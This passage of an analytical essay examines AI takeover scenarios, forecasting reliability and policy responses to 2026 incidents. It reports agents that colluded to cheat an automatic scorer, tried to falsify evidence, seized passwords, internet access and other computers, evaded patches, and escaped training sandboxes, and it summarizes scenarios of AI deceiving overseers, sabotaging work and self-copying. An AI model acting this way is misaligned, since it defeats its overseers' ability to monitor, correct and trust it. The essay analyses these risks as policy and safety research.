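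The public learns about incidents late and usually without a full explanation. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the companies on Manifold's list took a median of 70 days to disclose an incident, and that only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the cause. Lawmakers and competitors can't act on a warning during that delay.

A later case suggests that fixes can cause new problems. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but had never run them. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, OpenAI suspected that the behaviour came from training meant to make models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

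### How closely does July resemble the scenarios?

| Feature of the scenarios | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Misbehaviour starts small | The first message, two months earlier, asked for a missing file |
| People patch the fault and carry on | Agents found a way round the patch a day after the tests resumed |
| Many AI systems work together against people's wishes | About 1,200 did, though they quarrelled and some refused |
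| Systems deceive whoever judges them | They tried to, but they were aiming at an automatic scorer |
| Systems pursue a long-term goal of their own | Investigators found no sign of one |
| Systems behave well until they can win | The agents were noisy enough to crash a service |

METR's finding about the agents' motive matters most for deciding which scenario the incident supports. The agents investigated the process used to judge them and tried to falsify the evidence it relied on. If they had only wanted to steal answers, this would have been an extreme case of ordinary cheating. The factory in Christiano's story similarly colludes with its auditors, and Cotra argued that a system trained on rewards might try to take control of whatever determines those rewards. OpenAI also found that complex cheating became more common during one of the model's training runs and that the training reinforced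 it, which fits Cotra's account of how such a tendency could develop.

The incident gives much less support to the stories of Sable and Agent-4. Those systems have lasting goals, hide them from people for months and wait for the right moment to act. The July agents were trying to get a passing score on one test, and a system with such a narrow goal has little reason to want control of the world. They also wrote down their plans where OpenAI could read them and didn't seem to care whether it did.

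Even so, the incident weakens one objection to Karnofsky's argument, namely that AI systems might fail to coordinate. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours, and hundreds with different tasks later worked together, although no human had told them to. Most stood to gain, since they were looking for ways to cheat that would help all of them, and only some risked their own tasks for the group. Because the agents shared an interest and many were copies of the same model, the incident doesn't show that systems with conflicting goals or from rival companies would cooperate.

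It also shows that a system can do serious damage without pursuing power for its own sake. The agents sought passwords, internet access and control of other computers because these might help with the task. This was small-scale power-seeking in Carlsmith's sense, and it came from a goal that looks harmless.

### The pauses

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and slowed down. In August it announced a two-week pause in one kind of training, reinforcement learning, for the models it was preparing to release. It also postponed its largest planned training run and moved staff to security and alignment. It says these steps caused significant cost and delay. The postponed run began on 28 August, and on 3 September OpenAI started to release GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model so far.

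OpenAI paused training on 20 September after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the company's second pause in three months. It covered the most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

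OpenAI used the time to cut its training environments off from the internet and to have teams of agents try to break out of them. The agents reached the live internet in several ways. OpenAI fixed the flaws the agents had found and resumed training on 1 October. It said that none of these routes would have let an agent easily reach the internet while hiding from its monitors.

In October METR and Redwood Research reported that in an earlier pilot review they had found a weakness that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected the safeguards on its released products, but they hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

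On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. This may have been the most expensive act of restraint in response to a warning sign. In many takeover stories, the company sees a similar sign and releases the model anyway.

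Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards for them. It removed that promise in February 2026, months before the incidents became public. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The median lead between public models has lasted about seven weeks, so this condition could exempt Anthropic from pausing most of the time. But in August it paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, even though no promise required it to.

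### An accord without penalties

On 29 September the White House published a safety accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists its signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, they cover internal controls, audits and supervision by company boards, and the government was considering whether to make them binding.

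Officials and companies set some deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, a direct response to the events of July. None of these milestones limits how powerful a company's models may be or how quickly it may build them.

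Townsend (2026), in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, describes ten voluntary practices from three American agencies for detecting, reporting and recovering from incidents involving rogue AI agents. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, who will get access to unreleased models and internal data. One of them, METR, will study alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run. This access could partly close a gap shown in *AI 2027*, where outsiders don't know about the systems a company uses only internally.

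California responded more forcefully by suing OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the state alleges the company's culture puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has tested that claim yet. If lawsuits like this succeed, companies would pay for more of the damage their agents do to others, and would have a financial reason to be careful even if their leaders thought a takeover was impossible.

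### Did the warnings produce restraint?

The warning signs produced some response. Companies stopped training, gave up a release and let outsiders in, and at least two of these steps delayed the companies or cost them money. OpenAI's pauses totaled about 25 days, roughly half the typical lead between public models. Companies did more than we would expect if competitive pressure made them ignore every warning.

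But the restraint was brief and came late. OpenAI didn't stop the tests when its staff first saw the agents misbehaving in May, or when they traced the problem to a particular run in June. Competition may have contributed to the delay, but OpenAI says the information didn't reach the right people, and ordinary confusion could explain most of it. The change to Anthropic's policy is clearer evidence of competitive pressure, because whether the company pauses now reportedly depends on how close its rivals are.

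The nuclear comparison partly fits. A small version of the danger has now occurred, and the harm followed the decision to restart the tests within days. But there is no agreement that the next step would be catastrophic. Nobody died, and OpenAI said its customers' data was unaffected, so the companies could reasonably treat the incident as a serious security failure. Most of what they did would make sense even if there were no risk of a takeover.

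The agents also harmed OpenAI itself by taking over some of its computers, which would give a company reason to respond even if it cared little about the public. The climate comparison is more relevant to risks that a company shares with everyone else, and the response to those has been weaker. The accord calls for companies to control their models better while they continue to compete.

The year's events don't show what would happen if a repair took much longer, because in each case OpenAI found fixes within weeks that it considered good enough to continue. A company that discovered a fault it didn't know how to fix would have to choose between stopping indefinitely and continuing with a system it couldn't trust, while its rivals were a few weeks behind.

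## How far can scenarios and probability estimates be trusted?

The incidents of 2026 tested only the opening stages of the takeover scenarios. Readers have to judge the later stages by how plausible they seem, and people are bad at judging plausibility when a story is detailed.

### Why details persuade

A combination of events can't be more likely than any one of the events in it:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

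The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two things together to be more likely than one of them alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described Linda, an outspoken and very bright woman who cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 undergraduates whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. The second answer was chosen by 85% of them, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Linda sounds like a feminist, so the extra detail made the answer fit her better.

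Some psychologists later argued that many people had understood the question differently, for example by taking "probable" to mean something like "plausible". This may explain part of the result. But Tversky and Kahneman also had 125 students bet real money on sequences of die rolls, without mentioning probability. About 65% chose a sequence that could come up only if a shorter one they could have chosen also came up.

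Tversky and Kahneman's test of professional forecasters is closer to the case of AI. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that Russia would invade Poland and that the two superpowers would suspend relations, and gave an average of 0.47%, more than three times as high.

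Neither group saw the other's question, so no forecaster knowingly broke the rule. A reader of *AI 2027* is in a similar position, with one detailed route to a takeover and nothing to compare it with. But the result doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The first group may have guessed too low because nobody had reminded them of Poland. Likewise, a reader who gives takeover a 1% chance and the race ending of *AI 2027* a 2% chance has to change one of the figures, but the 1% may be the one that is wrong.

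Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and establishing that something could happen, but highly misleading as the main way of estimating probabilities. People tend to overestimate the chance that a plan will succeed when each step will probably work, and to underestimate the many unlikely ways it could fail. This bias makes stories in which an AI system carries out a long, clever plan seem more likely than they are. It does the same for stories in which developers carry out such a plan to stay in control, and the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* is partly a story of this kind.

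### Can one story stand for many?

Near the end of *What failure looks like*, Christiano concedes that any precise vision of catastrophe is highly unlikely. He then makes the more general claim that things probably won't go well if training routinely produces influence-seeking systems and people can't select against them. He could replace the cyberattack with a war, or the automated company with an automated police force, without affecting that claim. Karnofsky takes a similar view of a story he wrote for his blog, Cold Takes. He made it concrete so that readers could picture it. That made the details very unlikely to match the future, but he hoped to convey some of the dynamics that worry him.

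The arithmetic supports this defence if most variants of a story end the same way. If a story has 1,000 mutually exclusive variants, each with a 0.01% chance, there is a 10% chance that one of them happens. But in *AI 2027*, two changed votes on a committee separate the race ending, in which nearly everyone dies, from the ending in which people settle the solar system, so a future that closely resembled the race ending might still turn out well.

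Christiano's claim is less fragile because it depends on two conditions and hardly at all on particular events. The story helps explain why the conditions matter, but estimating a probability still requires evidence for each one, much as Carlsmith needed evidence for his premises.

### The forecasting record

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* is the most impressive example of a scenario that held up. He wrote it in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and anticipated the rise of chatbots, American restrictions on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says a reader who missed the date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. (Scott Alexander, who writes that blog, worked on *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.)

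This is one success, and people remember it partly because it succeeded. It also stopped before the hard part, 2027 and beyond. Kokotajlo promised a sequel about that period but didn't write one for years, and *AI 2027* eventually took its place.

*AI 2027* contains enough dates and figures for its writers to grade it. In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that progress on the quantitative measures in 2025 was about 65% as fast as predicted. At that rate, a development the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace.

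| Measure | Prediction for 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of coding | 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation of $500 billion | Reached in June | Reached by October |
| Leader's advantage over American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% figure depends on how the project combined the results for the 15 predictions. A simple average gives 75%, but seven of the predictions are about computing power, so the project averaged across categories instead. In July 2026 it separately revised its overall estimate towards 75%.

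One of the worst scores was for how much AI speeds up AI research. METR's experiment with experienced programmers had found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed them down, and AI Futures Project concluded that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. An author said in a comment on Second Thoughts that the low score mostly reflected this corrected starting point rather than slow growth during the year.

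Some of the scenario's predictions for 2026 have already turned out like those for 2025. It predicted that its leading company would have $55 billion in annualised revenue and a $2.5 trillion valuation. In September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's recurring revenue was near $70 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

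Another prediction may be impossible to grade. METR defines an AI system's "time horizon" as the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. The timeline model behind *AI 2027* implied that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take people about three working weeks. In May 2026 METR said it couldn't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours with its existing tasks.

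None of this tests the claims about takeover. In the story, Agent-4 doesn't begin to deceive its developers until September 2027. Nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong, as one reader remarked in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Someone who expected advanced AI to remain obedient could have made the same predictions about revenue, benchmarks and chip exports. Kokotajlo's record is a good reason to take his views on the pace of AI seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for his account of the goals AI systems will have.

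For the takeover story, the scenario's most important error may be giving the leading company too large a lead. The project writes a detailed course of events, checks whether the world is roughly following it, and then adjusts the speed, but a smaller lead changes the events themselves. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain can give up some months because it starts well ahead. A company with a lead of a few weeks would fall behind almost as soon as it paused, though its rivals would also be less likely to be left helpless by one dominant system.

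### A curve that reaches infinity

The dates in *AI 2027* came partly from a computer model. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), which was published in June 2025 and much discussed, found many problems in that model. titotal is the pseudonym of a computational physicist who says he is no expert on AI. He concentrated on the model's assumptions and structure and did not object to its small size (about 300 lines of code).

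According to *The practical value of flawed models*, a sympathetic response, much of the critique concerns the assumption that time horizons might grow superexponentially. In exponential growth, each doubling takes the same time. In superexponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first takes T and each later one takes 10% less, the total time for infinitely many doublings is:

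T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T

If the first doubling takes six months, the horizon becomes infinite after five years, whether it starts at one minute or one day. Under exponential growth, it would double only ten times in that period. The choice of curve can therefore affect the predicted date more than any measurement of what AI systems can do today.

An infinite horizon could make sense. A person who can manage a two-year project can probably manage a four-year one, and an AI system might likewise reach a point where longer tasks require few new skills. But a modeller needs a good reason to expect this by a particular date, and many curves fit a short series of past measurements.

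Lifland checked the critique for errors before titotal published it, and had already released an updated model on 8 June. titotal thought the update resolved some of his objections but that most still applied. The project replied that its model was the least bad one available, and that publishing it let people see where the dates came from. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomed the substance of the critique but argued that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

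The defence is only partly convincing. One participant in the debate pointed out that a bad formal model can be worse than none, citing the economist Paul Samuelson's prediction that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. But titotal could find the faults only because the project had published its assumptions and code, which made its forecast easier to correct than a bare prediction of "2027".

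One fault, a mistake in a graph the project had published, affected the later grading. Time horizons in 2025 grew at 66% of the pace shown by the curve on that graph, but at 104% of the pace the model actually implied.

The forecasts have changed too. AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025 and clarified in January 2026 how its timelines had changed. By February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. If these dates are right, people have more time to prepare than *AI 2027* suggested, but the critique does not settle whether Agent-4 would turn against them.

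### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2025 essay that even if AI systems can soon do most kinds of work, people might take decades to put them to use. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as large language models, from the products that companies build with it, such as a code editor. After that come early adoption, when some people begin to use the products, and adaptation, when people change how they live and work. Narayanan stresses that the gap between models and products is big, and that tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful.

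A hospital, for example, may have access to a model that passes every medical exam. The hospital still has to connect the model to its records, decide who is liable for mistakes, retrain its staff and satisfy regulators. Each delay gives people a chance to notice problems and adapt.

A course summary from Aalborg University says Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades, and think existing institutions are enough to keep people in control. They favour resilience over drastic measures against superintelligence, and think those measures would make things worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

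*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI normal or continuous with past technologies. It also concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable by 2035, but says the question that matters is whether AI might change human life more than any earlier technology. This is a fair criticism of inferring from a gradual start that AI is normal, though it isn't evidence that a sudden change will follow.

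Slow adoption matters more in some scenarios than in others. A company can use its own system for research before hospitals or banks adopt it, so slow adoption elsewhere is little obstacle to the middle part of *AI 2027*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were likewise in a company's internal tests. But the race ending also requires armies to accept AI-run weapons and robots to fill the world with factories, all within about three years. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is a strong reason to doubt those dates.

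Slow adoption is a weaker objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument would still hold if adoption took 50 years. The dispute is then whether people would use that time to adapt, and on this point Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence in existing institutions needs more support. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because they need people, and slow adoption could erode that need as surely as fast adoption.

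### The forecasters who kept disagreeing

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to test whether discussion could bring estimates of existential risk closer together. The participants were superforecasters and experts on the various risks. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says the two groups had different claims to knowledge about the future. The tournament had 169 participants and ran in four stages over four months, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

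The median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, according to Longterm Wiki. Their estimates barely converged, even though the two groups had months to persuade each other and a reason to try.

The institute then chose 22 people who disagreed even more strongly, 11 on each side, and had them work together in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Everyone in the concerned group was an expert on the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Again, neither side moved much towards the other.

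The participants also looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and might change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation such as METR would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The participants expected the answer to narrow the gap between the groups by only about 5%, or one percentage point.

The size of the original gap helps explain this. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. Short of a disaster, few events before 2030 could provide evidence that strong.

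Over the next 1,000 years, by contrast, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this result one of the most thought-provoking. It suggests that many sceptics doubted that the danger would come soon more than they doubted that it existed, although the 1,000-year question also covered outcomes less severe than extinction.

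*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), a peer-reviewed journal article, presents the collaboration as an exploration of the method's limits. The organisers chose people because they disagreed strongly, so a more ordinary group might have changed their views more. Both studies also predate the systems and incidents of the last three years, so their estimates are now out of date.

Some of the tournament's shorter-term questions have since had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examines 38 that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall. On AI, however, both groups expected too little progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* forecasting tournament gives the probabilities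 they had assigned to the results that language models actually achieved:

| Benchmark | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |

If the three results were independent, together they would be about 17 times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But the same advances in language models raised all three scores, so the results are closer to one surprise than three. They are a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates where those depended on slow progress. So far, they haven't shown that anyone was wrong to expect AI to be easy to control.

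In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute launched a panel of 339 experts who answer questions about AI roughly every month. In its survey of April and May 2026, the median expert expected AGI in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming it arrives this century. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical. The two groups now roughly agree about timing, which removes one possible source of their disagreement about risk, but they could still differ about what such systems would do.

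### What a precise number can hide

Exact figures in structured analyses can inspire too much confidence, just as vivid scenarios can. Cotra's earlier model of when transformative AI would arrive was far more careful than a story, and it predicted AI spending and the price of computing power quite well. But according to a retrospective by Alexander, which a reader quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the model assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, while the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, the first rate multiplies efficiency by less than 4 and the second by 243. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input, but the error was large enough to throw off the whole forecast.

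A single probability also doesn't show how much its author knows. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, illustrates this with a six-sided die. You know that one side has a star and that two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least 1/6 and could be as high as 4/6. CSET calls the lower figure belief and the upper one plausibility. It argues that uncertainty about AI risk is more like not knowing what is on the unseen sides than not knowing how the die will land.

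Reporting both figures would be more honest than giving only one, but both leave out any route to takeover that nobody has thought of. Writing a scenario may reveal such a route, though readers may then prepare for that one and forget the rest.

A wide range of risk estimates can still be enough for a decision. Carlsmith's low and high figures gave a risk between 1% and 40%. A government that accepts this range should pay for any safeguard that is worth its cost whenever the risk is above 0.5%, without waiting for a better estimate. If a safeguard is worth its cost only above 10%, the government would need to know which of Carlsmith's inputs were wrong.

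## How have these works shaped later writing and policy?

A later text may resemble an earlier one because its writers borrowed from it, or because both drew on the same older ideas. A citation is fairly good evidence of borrowing, while a similar plot is weak evidence. Agreement between two texts deserves less weight when one borrowed from the other. For example, if a government panel simply adapted *AI 2027*, its scenario would add no evidence about whether Kokotajlo and his colleagues were right, but the agreement would count for a little more if the panel had arrived at a similar story another way.

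A Canadian government exercise published in 2026 cites several of the best-known works on takeover. A British government exercise from the same year contains a scenario that looks a lot like *AI 2027* but doesn't cite it.

### A Canadian scenario with traceable sources

*AI National Security Scenarios* (Cass-Beggs and da Mota, 2026) describes a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian research institute, hosted it with the government's Privy Council Office. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives.

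The organisers combined three variables:

- how fast AI capabilities grow by 2030, with five possible values from a stall to superintelligence
- whether people can reliably control the systems, with two values
- whether the leading developers are many, two or one, with three values

This gives 5 × 2 × 3 = 30 combinations. The organisers chose five, preferring extreme cases because they thought governments had neglected them. Two of the five involve a controllable superintelligence. The organisers consider human control of such a system highly unlikely, but they included these scenarios because some companies and policymakers are counting on it.

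An AI takeover occurs in the scenario called "Rogue ASI" (artificial superintelligence). Cautious companies lose the race to reckless ones, and a system emerges with goals of its own. It pretends to be aligned, invents useful technologies, and secretly sabotages any that could threaten it. It pays, threatens or persuades people to do physical work for it, and it tries to stop anyone from building a rival. Once its robot factories can build more robot factories, it no longer needs people, and it destroys or disempowers them.

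Much of this follows Bostrom's sequence, but Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite more recent writers. They credit Carl Shulman with the idea that the system would recruit people, and cite Yudkowsky and Soares on extinction. They cite Carlsmith's 2025 essay on power-seeking for the claim that the system's goals would come to conflict with human ones as it gathers resources.

The Canadian scenario leaves out most of Carlsmith's conditions, such as the system's chances of success and any ethical limits on what it would do. In the scenario, conflict is close to inevitable once people build a superintelligence they can't control. This simplification is reasonable because a scenario has to follow one course of events, but an official who read only the scenario would find a firmer claim than Carlsmith made.

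The exercise also drops the distinction between unipolar and multipolar takeovers (by one rogue superintelligence or several), because Cass-Beggs and da Mota doubt that people would regain control if the systems fought one another. They assume that a world with both controllable and rogue superintelligences would be unstable, and that one kind would eventually disempower the other. In the AI Futures Project's story of competing systems, by contrast, the two kinds divide up space and leave the Earth to people.

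Carlsmith's essay and Clymer's two-year story both appeared in February 2025, so the workshop's organisers could have used them when they wrote the background paper for participants. The paper on AI-enabled coups that they cite came out in April, after the workshop. The citations are therefore better evidence of what influenced the published report than of what influenced the officials who attended.

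### The combination nobody developed

Fifteen of the 30 combinations involve systems that people can't control, and the organisers developed only those with superintelligence. They reasoned that less capable systems would be easier to control, and that businesses and governments would adopt controllable systems more widely, which would create more problems for officials to think about.

This left a gap that soon became important. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were far from superintelligent, yet they got around OpenAI's repairs within a day. In "AI Stall", the Canadian scenario whose AI is closest to that of 2026, people control their systems much better than they do now, and the main security concern is misuse. "Precarious Precipice", which assumes several more years of rapid progress, mentions that people might lose control of AI agents, but it too assumes that control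 is mostly good. It focuses mainly on misuse, accidents, arms races and gradual disempowerment.

Any method that reduces 30 combinations to five will leave gaps like this. The gaps are a problem mainly if readers take the five scenarios as a list of everything that could happen. Cass-Beggs and da Mota say their report isn't comprehensive and invite readers to vary the assumptions.

### When people are the ones who take over

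Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Such a coup wouldn't be an AI takeover, but analyzing it also requires explaining what advantage the group has, who could stop it, and why they don't.

Cass-Beggs and da Mota cite the paper when they recommend checks on the people who control AI. They explore the danger in a scenario called "Hyperpower", in which one company or government builds the first controllable superintelligence and uses it to hold back its competitors. A faction then gains control of the system, such as a chief executive and a few allies, or a political leader who also commands the army. The faction uses it to disempower rivals and could go on to impose its values on later generations.

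Better alignment would make this scenario easier to carry out, because the faction needs a system that obeys. The report therefore recommends political safeguards within companies, within countries and between countries, so that no single faction, leader or state controls the system.

Even an established democracy's checks and balances might fail if one faction controlled both the army and a superintelligence. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest that citizens might be safer if an international organisation controlled the system, with rival military powers as members. If one member tried to take it over, the others could threaten to retaliate.

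This would work only if the members could detect cheating. Workshop participants imagined a country that signs an agreement, pretends to destroy its superintelligence and carries on in secret. They also thought the first and main risk in the Hyperpower scenario was nuclear war, perhaps started by a rival that attacked before the gap in power became too wide. A false belief that someone was about to build a superintelligence could be enough to start a war.

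Measures that protect against a coup can also make a rogue system more likely. The workshop's overall advice particularly emphasized distributing control of advanced AI instead of concentrating it. But if each developer of superintelligence has an independent 5% chance of losing control of its system, the chance that at least one does so rises from 5% with one developer to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, with ten. Under the report's proposal, nobody should build such a system until a legitimate process has found the global risk tolerable. That would reduce both dangers, but it requires far more cooperation between governments than a separate remedy for either one.

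### Emergency plans

The report divides its recommendations into "no regrets" policies, which would help in most scenarios, and "necessary bets", which would help mainly in one. The "no regrets" policies include whistleblower protection and better defences against cyberattacks. The "necessary bets" include an international agreement that could stop anyone in the world from creating superintelligence.

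Some plans for dealing with a rogue system are drastic. Governments might isolate or destroy its data centre if they detected it early, but if it had already escaped, they might have to shut down the internet and many of the world's computers for a long time. They would therefore need paper records, isolated computers and ways to keep essential services running. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider this a last resort, because a capable system might hide or persuade people not to act until it was too late.

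They argue that even a 5% chance of human-level or superhuman AI within five years would justify preparing. This is convincing for cheap measures, such as keeping records on paper, but less so for expensive ones, whose value also depends on how likely such a system is to go rogue and whether an emergency shutdown would stop it. If those chances were 20% and 25%, the chance that such a system would arrive, go rogue and be stopped by a shutdown would be 0.25%. Preparing for a shutdown could still be worthwhile, but the argument would have to include its cost.

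### Britain's "Take-Off"

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) gives British officials five futures to test their policies against. In one, "Take-Off", AI systems automate AI research and by 2029 outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A partnership between American companies and the US government controls the best systems, with China close behind.

The leading system has learned unintended goals in training, including resisting control and gaining influence. It sabotages work that could limit its autonomy. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy itself to an outside server, but people dismiss the concern because of the race with China. Each incident looks isolated, each repair appears to work, and nobody can check its reasoning any more.

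Like *AI 2027*, the Government Office for Science's "Take-Off" scenario includes a race, sabotage, a leaked memo and repairs that seem to work. But the new edition's reference list includes neither *AI 2027* nor Carlsmith's report. "Take-Off" merges two scenarios from the Office's first set, written in 2023, which already covered misalignment. The main idea therefore didn't come from *AI 2027*, although some of the details could have come from there without being cited.

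The traceable influence comes from research papers and an earlier official report. The Government Office for Science cites technical work by Victoria Krakovna, Alexander Turner and others for the concern that AI agents might seek power or resources whatever their final goals are. It gives this standard argument about power-seeking without the stories that made the argument well known.

It cites the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 on how people might lose control. The report lists three ways: people gradually hand over their decisions, misaligned systems cause harm through cyberattacks or by influencing powerful people, or systems that run critical infrastructure malfunction. Christiano and Kulveit's group wrote about the first, and Bostrom about something like the second. The third need not be a takeover, since a faulty system can cause a blackout without having a goal of its own.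 Officials who plan for "loss of control" in this broad sense may spend most of their effort on failures that the takeover literature hardly discusses.

### How the British scenarios were built

The 2023 project consulted more than 70 experts. They worked with five uncertainties, each with two extreme outcomes, which gives 32 combinations. The organisers compared every outcome with every other and removed combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

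For 2026, the office kept most of this framework but separated the effect of AI on jobs from how widely people use it, bringing the number of uncertainties to six. It rewrote all the scenarios with new evidence and added a more hopeful one, in which international standards keep AI mostly secure. Its reviewers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind.

"Take-Off" is not a forecast. The experts voted for scenarios that were useful to compare, and the office deliberately gives no probabilities. Its inclusion shows only that the government thinks officials should consider such a future, not that the government thinks it is likely.

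The British story "Take-Off" also ends before the outcome is known. In 2030 its AI system controls critical infrastructure but hasn't yet used it against people. A short outlook to 2040 says the system could take extreme measures to keep or gain power, which in the worst case could threaten human existence. The race ending of *AI 2027* also reaches 2030 but continues until nearly everyone is dead. Officials deciding what to do before 2030 may find "Take-Off" more useful because it ends while their decisions could still affect the outcome.

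Two of the other British scenarios contain parts of a takeover. In "Open Frontier", AI progress slows, but operators sometimes lose control of their systems. The rogue systems coordinate large numbers of copies, accumulate resources, avoid shutdown and cause service outages. The Canadian organisers didn't develop this combination of modest ability and poor control, which is closer to what happened in July 2026. In "Transformation Economy", AI systems are generally safe, but people overrule them less and less and slowly lose influence. This scenario resembles *Gradual Disempowerment*, but again the reference list doesn't include that paper.

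### What the health department changed

The Department of Health and Social Care adapted three of the British scenarios, including "Take-Off", to test its own plans. It revised them based on interviews with clinicians, regulators, academics and people in the AI sector.

It assumed that advanced AI would exist and asked how the health system should use and govern it. It also redefined some of the uncertainties. On security, the Government Office for Science asked whether AI systems would remain controllable and act as intended, while the department asked whether its governance could manage risk without making the country less competitive.

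The new question is sensible for people who run hospitals, who can do more about it than about the original one, but it no longer concerns the AI systems' goals. A plan could pass this test and still depend on a system that was only pretending to be safe. An argument about power-seeking thus became part of a government scenario and then a question about regulation.

The original scenarios leave out any action by the British government so that officials can add their own policies and see what changes. One suggested exercise starts from a future that officials want and works backwards to the steps needed to reach it. Another introduces a shock, such as discovering that the safety checks agreed by governments and companies don't work because nobody can test a general system in every use. An official could use either exercise to explore what it would take for the leaked memo in "Take-Off" to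 lead to an investigation.

### Ten endings from a European think tank

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* (2025) also combines key variables, including whether automated AI research leads to rapid progress or progress levels off, and whether one actor dominates or many compete. It presents five scenarios with two endings each.

In "Plateau", companies train AI agents with automatic checkers, and the agents learn to trick the checkers instead of mastering their tasks. Christiano's factory and the July agents did something similar, but in "Plateau" the problem mostly holds AI back, because agents that cheat in training are less useful in practice.

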